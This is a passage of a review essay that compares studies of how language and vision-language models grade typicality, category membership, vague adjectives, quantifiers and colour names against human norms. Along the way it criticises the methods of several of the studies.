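Most of this work concerns broad categories such as "bird". Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, studied narrower ones such as "dog", "fir tree" and "drinking glass". They asked 365 Italian speakers to list examples for 187 such concepts. For each concept, they took the examples people produced most and least readily, and tested whether a model assigned a higher probability to the first in a sentence of the form "X is a type of dog". Eight open models did so between 41% and 73% of the time, depending on the model and the group of concepts, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 70% when the two examples differed widely in how readily people produced them, and 59% when they differed little.

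The same models were much better at identifying the category. Given up to ten examples produced by people, they chose the right concept out of 187 between 84% and 98% of the time. Some examples made this easier by including the category's name, as many Italian names for kinds of fir do. When the models had to choose among 12 broader categories, such as plants and vehicles, they were right only 38% to 64% of the time.

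In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in more models and drew a much bolder conclusion. They digitised norms for 1,049 items from two studies by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, and collected embeddings from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

They first tested whether the embeddings fall into human categories. They sorted the items into as many groups as there were human categories using k-means, a standard procedure that places a centre point for each group, assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its items and repeats until nothing changes. They then compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55, each measured at its best layer (one of the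 successive stages at which it processes text). BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat far larger models.

Their second test compared embedding similarity with human typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. Llama 3.1 70B's input embeddings scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on the three sets of norms, while Word2vec scored between 0.35 and 0.44. Layers that separated categories well were generally worse at ordering the items within them.

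Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure. The claim about boundaries goes beyond the evidence. K-means clustering puts every item in exactly one group, so it can show how well a model separates categories but little about where each category ends. For example, it can show that bookends are closer to furniture than to fruit, but not whether bookends are furniture, which is the question that divided McCloskey and Glucksberg's students.

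The paper also has inconsistencies. The main text gives an average clustering score of about 0.45 for the starting embeddings, but no language model scores above 0.29 in the appendix's detailed results. The main text also describes typicality as an item's similarity to the name of its category, while the appendix describes it as similarity to the centre of a cluster. Vemuri and colleagues found that such a choice made little difference in their own models, but the figures for individual models need some caution.

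### The argument about compression

Shani and colleagues explain the difference between models and people as a difference in strategy. Models, they argue, compress information aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that are richer and more useful. They support this with a score that adds two costs:

L = I(X; C) + β × D

I(X; C) is the information, in bits, that an item's group gives about which item it is. D is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. The weight β sets how much distance counts, and the researchers set it to 1. A low score means a good compromise between low I(X; C) and low D. With 1,000 items in ten equal groups, I(X; C) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Putting all the items in one group reduces it to zero but makes the distances large. If each item has its own group, the distances are zero but I(X; C) rises to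 about 10 bits.

The groups found by k-means had lower scores than the human categories in every comparison. But k-means forms groups by keeping distances short within the model's own embeddings. Human categories did not arise that way, so they are almost certain to look more spread out in those embeddings. The norms also deliberately include poor examples, such as a bandaid as clothing, which increases the spread further. A fairer test would also measure both groupings in a space built from people's judgments of similarity, where the human categories might well have the lower scores. The result is therefore weak evidence that people and models organise concepts by different principles.

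### Ratings on request

The first chat model results matched human typicality ratings considerably better than earlier methods had. In *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, Heyman and Heyman (2023) asked the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, to rate lists of items for typicality, much as the original experimenters had asked people. They used Dutch norms for 15 categories, with the items translated into English, and English norms for 11. The average correlation with the mean human ratings was 0.58 for the Dutch norms. For the English norms, it was 0.64 with younger adults and 0.60 with older ones. The best embedding method from the 2019 study had averaged 0.37 on the same Dutch norms, and the best method of Renner and colleagues had averaged 0.55 on the English ones.

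The correlation of 0.97 between the two halves of Rosch's sample is too strict a benchmark for a correlation of 0.6, because it compared group averages, and any one person's ratings agree less well with an average. Heyman and Heyman therefore treated ChatGPT as a 29th participant alongside the 28 people who had rated each Dutch category. Its agreement with the group average was slightly below that of the typical participant. It agreed with the average better than all 28 people did for musical instruments, but less well than any of them for birds.

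When ChatGPT rated the same items again a few days later, its two sets of ratings correlated at 0.86 for the Dutch items and 0.84 for the English ones. In an earlier study that Heyman and Heyman cite, people's repeated ratings correlated at 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and 0.80 after one to four weeks. ChatGPT was about as consistent as a person asked again the next day. Its inconsistency explains little of the remaining disagreement with people. The usual correction for noise, which divides the correlation by the square root of the retest correlation, raises the correlation with human ratings from 0.58 to only about 0.63.

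In 2025, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues extended this to other languages in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on eight categories in five languages. They told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in the country concerned and to rate each item from 1 to 10, then averaged ten answers per item. The correlations with local norms were 0.74 for French, 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese.

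The low Portuguese figure is hard to interpret because those norms came from children, while all the others came from adults. The German norms came from only 20 people, who had no time limit. The amount of training text does not explain the pattern well. By one outside estimate, French made up 2.9% of the training text and Spanish 2.8%, yet their correlations differed by 0.30.

When Gupta and colleagues prompted the model in Spanish or German, its ratings correlated with the American norms at more than 0.58, higher than with the Spanish or German norms. The comparison is not quite fair, because the cross-language figures use only items that appear in all five sets of norms, often about ten per category. Still, the result is what one would expect if the model applied one largely American ranking in several languages.

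OpenAI's models also do well at rating other properties of words. *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli* describes how Trott had GPT-4 rate words for properties such as how concrete they are and how easy they are to picture. Correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.47 to 0.86, depending on the property.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are old models, and there is no reason to treat 0.6 or 0.7 as a limit for newer ones.

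### Why the two kinds of result differ

| Study | Measure | Correlation with human norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 test of word2vec | Embeddings | 0.29 |
| Misra and colleagues | Probability of the category word | 0.24 to 0.41 |
| Renner and colleagues | Embeddings with meanings separated, plus WordNet | Above 0.5 |
| Vemuri and colleagues | Embeddings, text models | 0.09 to 0.43 |
| Shani and colleagues | Embeddings | Mostly below 0.2 |
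| Heyman and Heyman | Requested ratings, GPT-3.5 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Requested ratings, GPT-4o-mini | 0.17 to 0.74 |

The simplest explanation is that the chat models were bigger and better, which may well account for part of the gap because the two groups of studies used different models. But among the models that Shani and colleagues tested, size made little difference to the typicality correlations. If size helps, embedding similarity apparently doesn't reflect the improvement.

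A more plausible explanation is that the cosine is a crude way to read an embedding. It always uses all the numbers in the same way, while later stages of the model can use only those that matter for a particular question. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how birdlike something is and one for something irrelevant, such as the word's formality. Let "bird" be (3, 4), "robin" (3, 0) and "penguin" (1, 1). The cosine with "bird" is 0.6 for the robin and 0.99 for the penguin, so the penguin looks far more typical. A later stage that used only the first number would score the robin higher, at 3 to the penguin's 1.

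The same thing can happen in real embeddings, even though they contain thousands of numbers, and the result for word2vec suggests that it does. Word2vec outscored Llama 3.1 70B by a wide margin, although Llama can describe the habits of almost any bird. This is more likely because typicality is easier to find in word2vec's embeddings than because word2vec has learned more about it. Everything word2vec learned is in its embeddings, whereas Llama's starting embeddings go through dozens of further layers, and the later layers have to help predict the next word as well as represent the current one.

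A request for a rating also supplies information that a bare comparison of embeddings lacks. It names the category, which makes clear that "orange" means the fruit, and it specifies typicality rather than association of any kind. Heyman and Heyman also put all the items of a category in one list, so that ChatGPT could rate them relative to one another. Renner and colleagues achieved an improvement just by separating word meanings, which suggests that some of this information makes a difference.

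Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because outsiders have no access to their internal embeddings. Their findings therefore do not cover the strongest models. The larger problem is that a low correlation between cosine similarity and human typicality ratings is hard to interpret in any model, open or closed. The best test would take one open model and compare its cosine similarities, word probabilities and requested ratings with the same set of human norms. A fourth measure could come from a small program trained to predict typicality from the embeddings and tested on categories it had not seen. If that program did well where the cosine did badly, it would show that the embeddings contain typicality information that the cosine misses.

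The ratings show that a model can report which birds people find typical, but not that typicality influences its answers when nobody mentions it, as it influences people's inferences about robins and penguins. Misra and colleagues tested for this influence using invented properties, but on models from 2020 and earlier. The experiment would be worth repeating with current models.

### Whether the norms are in the training data

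Rosch published her ratings in 1975, and textbooks have since used the robin and the penguin as their example. Training data drawn from a large part of the internet almost certainly includes descriptions of robins as typical birds, and may include Rosch's tables themselves. Gupta and colleagues warn that they cannot rule this out for GPT-4o-mini. The risk is growing because Shani and colleagues have put their digitised norms online in a form that is easy to download and include in training data.

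A test of typicality is contaminated if the model's training data includes the list of human typicality ratings, because the model could then repeat the ratings without having a graded category at all. Learning how people talk about robins from millions of ordinary sentences doesn't count as contamination, since researchers want to know whether such learning produces human-like categories.

GPT-3.5's results suggest that it did not copy the Dutch norms wholesale. If it had memorised them, its correlation with them should have been close to 1 in every category. The correlation was 0.92 for musical instruments but 0.19 for birds, the category that textbooks discuss most. The model may still have partly memorised some lists, and it may also have learned from textbooks a general tendency to rate robins high and penguins low.

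Researchers can avoid contamination by testing models on new human data. Pedrotti and colleagues collected their Italian lists in 2023 and had not released them when they tested the models, so no model could have memorised them. The models' performance was mediocre. Their scores may have been lower than in earlier studies because contamination had inflated the earlier results, but the differences in language, category level and measure, or the use of fairly small models, could also explain the gap.

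Some evidence suggests that memorising statements would not help a model do much beyond repeating them. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) studied how models learn links between categories and features, such as "airplanes are fast". They trained a small model from scratch on children's stories to which they had added facts about invented categories. Repeating the bare fact word for word made the model worse at adjusting to context, for example at treating "fast" as less likely for airplanes with broken engines. A mixture of examples, exceptions and explanations worked better. Two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 3, also used features less flexibly when the training data often stated them word for word. The study tested features, not typicality, and the model trained from scratch had only 68 million parameters. But it suggests that contamination could be detected by checking whether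 a model that gives human-like ratings also draws human-like inferences from them.

### Doubtful members

Typicality norms don't show where a category ends. A model could rank birds by typicality as people do and still classify penguins as non-birds or bats as birds. McCloskey and Glucksberg's items are the natural test of category boundaries, because students had judged them for membership. Shani and colleagues included these items but analysed clusters and typicality, not the share of students who accepted each item as a member.

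The most useful test items would be those for which Hampton found that typicality does not match membership, such as aquatic mammals as fish and tomatoes as fruit. A model that judged membership by typicality alone would get these wrong. Easy items would be almost useless, since any competent model will get them right.

Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, tested membership directly with a different kind of doubtful case, using questions of the form "Is a fake watch still a watch?" for 798 combinations of an adjective and a noun. Half of the 12 adjectives, such as "fake" and "counterfeit", often exclude a thing from the noun's category, while the rest, such as "useful" and "homemade", usually don't. People answered on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". They agreed that a counterfeit dollar is not a dollar, but were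 divided over whether a fake crowd is a crowd and whether a homemade cat is a cat, perhaps because a homemade cat has to be a toy or a sculpture.

The researchers had not published the human answers when developers trained the models, so the models could not have copied them directly. Ross and colleagues also used a large collection of web text as a stand-in for the models' training data, and 180 of the combinations never appeared in it. Almost all the models did as well on these as on common combinations, so they must have worked out the answers from the two words in some way, rather than remembering what people had said about each combination.

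Ross and colleagues wanted to know whether a model reproduces the whole spread of human answers. They first checked whether its single most probable answer fell within one standard deviation of the human average. The best model's answer did so for about 95% of the combinations, but the test was too easy. A rule that always answered "definitely yes" for adjectives like "useful" and "unsure" for adjectives like "fake" did nearly as well.

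Their second test compared the model's probabilities for the five answers with the shares of people who had chosen each one. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

| Answers compared with people's | Adjectives like "fake" | Adjectives like "useful" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
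| Qwen 2 72B | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Llama 3 70B did best overall, giving answers that were reasonably human-like, by the researchers' standard, for 75% of the combinations. But it succeeded mainly on the easy half. For adjectives like "fake", where people disagree most, it did worse than a rule that gave each of the five answers the same probability. It answered "definitely yes" too often and rarely used "unsure". For homemade cats, its divergence from people was 1.00, the worst possible score. An average over all items can therefore hide poor performance on the cases that matter for vagueness.

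Some of the excess certainty may come from post-training. Ross and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful discourages them from answering "unsure". On the question in the paper's title, most models answered that artificial intelligence is "definitely" still intelligence, whereas people tended to choose "probably yes".

People may also disagree because they imagine different things. One person might picture a fake crowd as paid actors, who do form a crowd, while another pictures a row of dummies. To imitate this, the researchers had Llama 3 70B write 12 short stories about each combination and then judge membership in each story. For homemade cats, the model wrote about knitted and cardboard cats, which brought its answers much closer to people's and reduced the divergence from 1.00 to 0.33. Over all combinations, however, the method did worse than reading the probabilities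 directly, with an average divergence of 0.24 instead of 0.17.

Much of the disagreement disappeared when the experimenters supplied the story themselves. They used 28 combinations, each with one story written to favour a yes and one written to favour a no. People mostly gave the intended answer, and the three strongest models did about as well as people. Many of the original questions were therefore doubtful because they left out facts, not because they were borderline cases in the strict sense. The experiment shows that these models could apply a noun sensibly once they had the relevant facts, but not how they would handle cases that remain doubtful when all the facts are known.

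## Adjectives, quantifiers and colour words on measurable scales

Questions about fake crowds and homemade cats have unclear answers partly because they leave out facts. A thermometer reading or a count supplies those facts, so any remaining doubt about whether a room at 65°F is warm or whether 30 apples are many comes from the word. Researchers have used temperatures, numbers and colours to find where models and people start to apply a word. Unlike typicality norms, these experiments can show both the average threshold in the threshold model and how widely thresholds vary.

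### Two studies from 2021

Misra and Rayz (2021), in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, tested a version of RoBERTa on the words "freezing", "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot". The model had been trained to fill in missing words and then to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They paired statements such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" with conclusions such as "It is warm in the living room" and recorded the probability the model gave to "follows". The temperatures ran from −50 to 122 degrees in Fahrenheit or with no unit, and from −50 to 50 in Celsius. Each temperature appeared with each of five places and with no place, which made 13,410 pairs in total.

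The scores were noisy but mostly sensible. With no unit given, 70 degrees in the living room scored 0.93 for "cool", 0.90 for "warm", 0.71 for "hot" and 0.002 for "cold". At 0 degrees in the bedroom, "cool" scored 0.96, the same as "freezing". Hardly anyone would call such a bedroom cool, although anything freezing is at least cool. Asking what follows from a statement is therefore a poor way to find out which word a speaker would choose.

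Misra and Rayz also tested a proposal by Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets, that "very" squares the degree to which a word applies, so that a man who is tall to degree 0.8 is very tall to degree 0.64. The power of the "warm" scores that best reproduced the "hot" scores was close to 2 with all three kinds of unit, so "hot" behaved roughly like "very warm". They found no such pattern among the cold words. The fit was also loose. Anything hot should be at least warm, but "warm" scored higher than "hot" in only about three quarters of the cases in Fahrenheit or with no unit.

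The model handled Celsius poorly. At 50°C (122°F), its scores leaned towards "cold" rather than "hot". When no unit was given, its scores were close to its Fahrenheit scores, so it had apparently learned to assume Fahrenheit, as Americans do, and often failed to adjust when the question specified another scale.

Misra and Rayz collected no human ratings, so their results show a graded pattern but not whether it matches human judgments. Some newer work also lacks human ratings, such as *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), which tests words like "slightly" in a single model.

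In *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness*, Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021) compared people with LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures and was trained on examples with a single correct answer. They took yes/no questions about photographs, such as "Is it sunny?", from two standard datasets, VQA and GQA. The questions used "sunny", "cloudy", "new", "old", "adult" and "young", with 32 to 264 examples per word.

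Ten people answered each question in VQA, and the researchers counted a picture as borderline if even one of them disagreed with the rest. That made 49% of the pictures borderline. For "sunny", LXMERT's accuracy was 99.7% on the clear pictures and 69.8% on the borderline ones. Accuracy also fell for every other word in both collections, except for "old" in GQA. Some of this fall was unavoidable, because where people disagree, the "correct" answer is at best the one most of them gave. Even so, this is another example of easy cases inflating an overall score.

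People who answered on a slider from "no" to "yes" placed borderline pictures near the middle, and their average answers formed an S-shaped curve. They also agreed fairly well about which pictures belonged in the middle, although the researchers had excluded anyone who often disagreed with the majority about which half of the slider was right. LXMERT's scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1. In every case it assigned more than 98% of its probability to "yes" and "no" combined, even though its vocabulary included "partly cloudy" and "overcast".

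To measure the difference, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of scores. LXMERT's typical error was about ten times larger than people's and about as large as the error for random numbers. A separate text-only test gave the same result. Ten people rated the truth of 96 statements such as "a T-shirt is an archaic term for clothing". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report a curve-fitting error of 0.051 for people and 0.326 for random numbers, and the error for every text model was near or above the random figure.

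This comparison makes the models look worse than they were. The pictures were ordered by average human rating, so the human points could only rise, and a smooth curve was bound to fit them well. Scores of 0 and 1 also produce large errors, so a model that departed from a clean step in only a tenth of cases would have an error of about 0.32, the same as random numbers. But a clean step would have fitted almost perfectly, because a steep S-shaped curve is nearly a step. A sharp boundary alone therefore can't explain LXMERT's poor fit. Its confident answers switched back and forth between "yes" and "no" across the borderline region.

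### Quantifiers in photographs

In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) studied quantifiers, words such as "few" and "many" that express amounts. They chose 1,089 photographs, each showing between 2 and 100 objects of one kind, such as apples or birds, with an equal number of photographs in each range of three counts. For each photograph they wrote one statement without a quantifier and five like "There are many apples in the image", with "few", "a few", "some", "many" and "a lot of". Using a slider, 203 native English speakers each rated the accuracy of 100 statements, for a total of 20,300 ratings.

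Ratings of "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects, along nearly identical curves. Ratings of "few" and "a few" fell, and those of "some" fell more gently. Wong and colleagues then estimated separate effects for the number of objects, the share of the picture the objects covered, and their usual real-life size, which people had rated for an earlier database.

| Quantifier | Number of objects | Share of picture covered | Normal size |
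|---|---|---|---|
| few | −0.37 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| a few | −0.38 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| some | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| many | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| a lot of | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Each figure shows how many standard deviations the rating changes when a factor increases by one standard deviation, beyond the change for the plain statement. Number mattered most, but for "many" the effect of normal size was more than a third as large. People were more willing to say "many" of large things such as elephants than of the same number of small things such as apples, so the threshold for "many" depends on more than number. The analysis explained only half of the variation in the ratings, even with all three factors and allowances for differences between people and kinds of object.

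### Three ways of questioning the same models

Wong and colleagues tested five open vision-language models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters, which take pictures and text as input. They first asked, "How would you describe the amount of apples in the image?" and measured the probability of each of six full statements as a reply. They then asked the models to rate each statement from 0 to 100. Finally, they gave four of the models the statements as lettered options and measured the probability of each letter. The correlation between the models' results and human ratings depended on the method.

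| Model | "a few", full statement | "a few", lettered options | "many", full statement | "many", lettered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Molmo | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.17 | 0.28 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The fifth model, BLIP-2, reached only 0.14 for "many" with full statements and had a negative correlation for "a few".

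Asking the models for a number worked badly. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP usually gave none. The two LLaVA models and Molmo gave numbers, but mostly from the ends of the scale, which people chose only for the plain statements. The LLaVA models also rated "some" as accurate however many objects there were. Wong and colleagues suggest that the models took "There are some apples" to mean only that there are apples, which is true of a picture with 60 of them.

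The resemblance to people disappeared when the researchers asked "How would you describe the image?" instead of asking about the amount. The LLaVA models then gave "a lot of" the highest probability whatever the picture showed. That question allows many replies unrelated to quantity, so a general preference for one phrase can hide any effect of the number of objects.

Wong and colleagues conclude that producing a quantifier and judging one rely on different processes in these models. That may be true, but they asked people only for judgments. Someone who accepts "There are some apples" for a picture of 60 apples would probably say "a lot of apples" when asked to describe it. Choosing between lettered options is a third task, in which a statement can score badly merely because another is better. People's answers would presumably also vary between the three tasks, and we would need human data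 from all three to know how much of the models' inconsistency is unusual.

Molmo's results are harder to explain by the difference between describing and judging, which should change the shape of a curve but not reverse its direction. When the researchers measured full statements, Molmo's probability for "many" tended to fall as human ratings rose. When the model chose among lettered answers, the probability tended to rise with the ratings.

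The correlations are moderate, but noise in the human ratings also limits how high they could be. The 20,300 ratings cover 6,534 pairs of picture and statement, or about three ratings per pair. With so few ratings to average, even a model that matched the population exactly would have a correlation well below 1.

### Proportions of squares and circles

A model may use "many" oddly because it misjudges how many objects it sees. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) separates this problem from the meaning of the word. In the study, 240 people, 40 for each of six languages, saw pictures containing 100 black squares and white circles in varying proportions. They chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" for the squares and estimated the proportion of squares, so the researchers could compare each participant's choice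 of word with their estimate.

They tested five models in the same way. The two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, estimated proportions much more accurately than the other three. One of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, also put the quantifiers in the human order, from "a few" through "some" and "many" to "most". The other, GLM-4.6V, rarely used "many" and used "some" instead. The three non-reasoning models mostly got the order wrong. Half of GPT-4o's uses of "most" fell between 40% and 70%, although "most" strictly requires more than 50%.

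Even the reasoning models placed the words differently from people. People used "most" most often for proportions of 91–100%, while the reasoning models used it most often for 51–70%. For "many", the middle half of answers ranged from 40% to 80% for people and from 30% to 50% for the models.

The two differences may have the same cause. If a model uses "most" whenever squares outnumber circles, which fits the dictionary definition, it will rarely use "many" above 50%. People apparently keep "most" for large majorities. They also had no option such as "nearly all", so "most" was the strongest word available for a picture with 95 squares. The models may have learned the literal meaning of "most" but not the human habit of saving it for cases where a weaker word would be misleading.

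The narrower range for "many" is weak evidence that the models have a sharper concept of the word. Montero and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it, while the human answers came from 40 different people per language. Forty runs of one model at temperature 0 will vary less than forty people, whatever the model has learned about "many".

### Exact and vague quantifiers

In *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that language models were better at exact words than at vague ones. They were testing the opposite expectation, which comes from distributional semantics, the theory that a word's meaning can be learned from the contexts in which it occurs. Because language models learn from usage, they might be expected to do better with vague words, whose meaning depends on convention, than with exact words, whose meaning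 depends on logic and arithmetic.

The researchers asked questions such as whether many balls are yellow if 234 out of 500 are. They also replaced "many" with "few", "more than half" or "less than half". Each quantifier had 1,000 questions, with totals from 10 to 1,000. They recruited 100 people per quantifier and excluded 38 of the 400 for failing attention checks. They tested 15 models, averaging over five wordings of each question. For people, the threshold was the proportion at which half the answers were "yes". For models, they used the probability of "yes" in the same way, then measured how far each model's threshold was from the human one.

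Zhang and colleagues conclude that models matched people better on exact quantifiers in nearly every group they tested. Their table of average differences between the models' thresholds and people's supports this for OpenAI's models but not for the open models.

| Models | "many" | "more than half" | "few" | "less than half" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT models | 0.157 | 0.067 | 0.277 | 0.168 |
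| Open models after instruction training | 0.161 | 0.309 | 0.104 | 0.209 |
| Open models before instruction training | 0.210 | 0.313 | 0.163 | 0.341 |

In both groups of open models, the vague word was closer to human use than its exact counterpart. The paper also says that the GPT models were consistently the closest to people, but this contradicts its table, where they have the largest difference of all for "few". The main finding is therefore secure only for three OpenAI models from 2024.

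Zhang and colleagues also report that "few" and "less than half" were harder for models than "many" and "more than half", but again the table shows this consistently only for the GPT models. *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (2023), which compares models with people on adjectives such as "strong", makes the general point plausible. The models' estimates were often human-like, but the models had trouble with negation and antonyms.

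### What the result means for learning from usage

If the finding holds for the GPT models, it is a paradox in Zhang and colleagues' view, because these models learn from text and should therefore be best at graded, conventional meaning. They reply to several possible objections, arguing for example that additional training on human preferences does not stop a model from learning through use. They also point out that the models had trained on a lot of mathematics and code, which would help with "more than half".

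The paradox is weaker than they suggest, because the experiment compared only the positions of thresholds. The theory predicts that models will capture gradedness, but this study would count a model as failing if its curve for "many" had exactly the right gradual shape and was placed ten points too low.

A bias towards "yes" also moves gradual curves further than steep ones. As in the earlier example of "tall", the boundary shifts by the size of the bias divided by the steepness of the model's scores. Suppose the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores grows by 1 for each percentage point around the boundary of "more than half", but by only 0.1 around the boundary of "many". Adding 1 to the "yes" score then moves the first boundary by 1 percentage point and the second by 10. A model that had learned both expressions equally well would therefore still look worse on "many".

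The human threshold for "many" is less certain because each question went to about five people and the thresholds for vague words varied more. A fair comparison between models and people would subtract the difference between two groups of people on the same word.

The models' errors may reflect ordinary usage. As the total grew, people's threshold for "many" stayed at about the same proportion, while in 11 of the 15 models it fell more steeply. A model that counted 100 yellow balls as many, whatever the total, would have a threshold of 50% with 200 balls and 10% with 1,000. English allows this reading, as when someone says that many people died in a war that killed a small fraction of the population. VAQUUM's participants used "many" in a similar way, because the pictures showed them a number of objects and no total. Zhang and colleagues had worded their question to suggest proportions, and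 people responded to that wording more readily than the models did. The models were less sensitive to context in this respect, but that does not show that usage is a poor source for learning vague words.

### Colour names

Colours vary continuously, and people divide them into named categories with fairly stable centres and gradual boundaries, as *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026) explains. Researchers can therefore test models on both clear examples and the colours in between. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) did this with 330 standard colour chips long used to study colour naming in different languages. The models had to name each chip with one basic word, without modifiers such as "light" or compounds such as "blue-green".

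Gomez-Villa and colleagues report that the models were 94–98% accurate on 111 strongly coloured chips that people name consistently, and 70–83% accurate on the full set. Their detailed results for six models range more widely, from 83% to 100% on the 111 chips and from 64% to 83% on the full set.

The drop fits the pattern for "sunny", but the standard for the full set was a pair of computer programs that predict how people name colours, not people themselves. The one-word rule also forces a choice on chips between blue and green, where the model and the program can differ without either being wrong, as two people would. Without knowing how often a person agrees with the two programs, we can't tell whether 75% is poor or close to the best possible.

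In a larger test, the researchers showed six models 957 colours and let them name each one freely 100 times. GLM4.1V called a wide range of shades simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue" and "dark blue". GLM4.1V had 24 names that it gave to at least one colour in all 100 answers, and Qwen2.5 had only two. A model that alternates between "blue" and "light blue" is changing how specific it is rather than contradicting itself, so these counts may exaggerate the difference in consistency. Each model also ran at its own default temperature, which makes the counts harder to compare. In all the models, "green" covered the widest range of hues and "yellow" and "orange" covered narrow ones, much as in human colour categories.

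Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, reversed the task by asking which colour best fits a word. They collected answers from 325 people for 100 words, using the 480 colours of the board game Hues and Cues. They compared these answers with those of 162 models that give pictures and words comparable embeddings. Each model's answers were the colours whose embeddings were most similar to the word's. The models' answers resembled people's for foods and plants but diverged for abstract words and popular culture. For some of the words with the worst mismatches, the models defaulted to the same blue. When a word loosely fits many colours, people's answers spread across the board, but a model's nearest match can be one arbitrary colour, which does not express graded uncertainty.

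### Graded colour categories without words

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared models with graded human categories instead of single names. The categories came from *COLIBRI Fuzzy Model* (Shamoi, Toganas and colleagues, 2025), a study in which people categorised colours. The COLIBRI paper gives the sample as 2,496 people in one place and 1,071 in another, perhaps because the researchers ran several surveys. From the answers, they derived 86 overlapping categories, so a colour can belong partly to "red" and partly to "dark red".

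Igali and Shamoi showed the 330 standard colours to eleven image models and measured how different each pair of colours was in the model's embeddings. They then used the Spearman correlation to compare these differences with the differences between the colours' human memberships, for more than 54,000 pairs. Some agreement is guaranteed, because colours that look alike tend to have the same name. To remove it, they calculated a partial correlation:

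p = (r_mh − r_mg × r_hg) / √((1 − r_mg²)(1 − r_hg²))

Here r_mh is the correlation between the model and the human categories, r_mg is the correlation between the model and a standard measure of visible colour difference, and r_hg is the correlation between the human categories and that measure. If these were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the partial correlation would be about 0.32, so visible similarity would account for nearly half of the original 0.6.

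When the researchers sorted the colours into clusters, all eleven models matched the human categories about equally well, scoring between 0.27 and 0.36, where chance gives about 0. The models differed much more in the graded comparison, where the correlation with human memberships ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 and the partial correlation from −0.03 to 0.47. As in Shani and colleagues' study of typicality, a test of broad categories missed differences in the structure within each category.

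The two best models were masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, without any text. Their partial correlations were 0.47 and 0.46, while the best of the other models, trained on pictures with captions, reached 0.28. Taken at face value, this means a model can acquire graded colour categories without learning how people use colour words.

The control may not be strong enough for that conclusion. COLIBRI calculates membership from a colour's hue, saturation and intensity, which can be calculated directly from the pixel values that masked autoencoders learn to reconstruct. The measure of visible difference that Igali and Shamoi controlled for uses another colour space. The remaining similarity could therefore reflect the geometry of hue, saturation and intensity rather than human categories. Also controlling for distances in those three quantities would help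 to distinguish between these explanations.

### Position, width and context

Models resemble people most in how they order cases on a measurable scale. They are usually more likely to use "hot" for higher temperatures, and the better vision-language models are more likely to use "many" for larger numbers. Models match people less reliably on where a word's boundary falls. The clearest evidence is the reasoning models' use of "most", because they could estimate the proportions and still placed the word's typical use some 30 or 40 percentage points lower than people did.

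Most of the evidence on width suggests that models draw sharper boundaries than people, but each study with that result has another possible explanation. LXMERT had learned from single correct answers, the LLaVA models handled the rating scale badly, and the runs at temperature 0 suppressed variation. RoBERTa's scores were graded, but nobody compared their width with human data. Testing whether a model's "many" is too sharp would require full curves at several temperatures, from the same model before and after post-training, and a human curve for comparison. None of these studies did that, and their models are all much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026.

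Context is a harder test than a fixed scale because the correct boundary changes with the context. *Is the Red Square Big?* (2019) tested whether models could learn "big" and "small" from artificial scenes in which a shape's size counts only in relation to the shapes around it. It found that no model learned an abstract meaning for these words that it could combine with other words. Later models respond to context, though not always as people do. In VAQUUM, LLaVA-OneVision's use of "many" depended on the objects' normal size as well as their number, as people's did. In Gomez-Villa and colleagues' study, models gave the same colour different names on different objects. People's knowledge of objects also influences their colour judgments, but the study had no human answers for the same objects, so it cannot show whether the models' names changed in the same direction or by the same amount as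 people's would.

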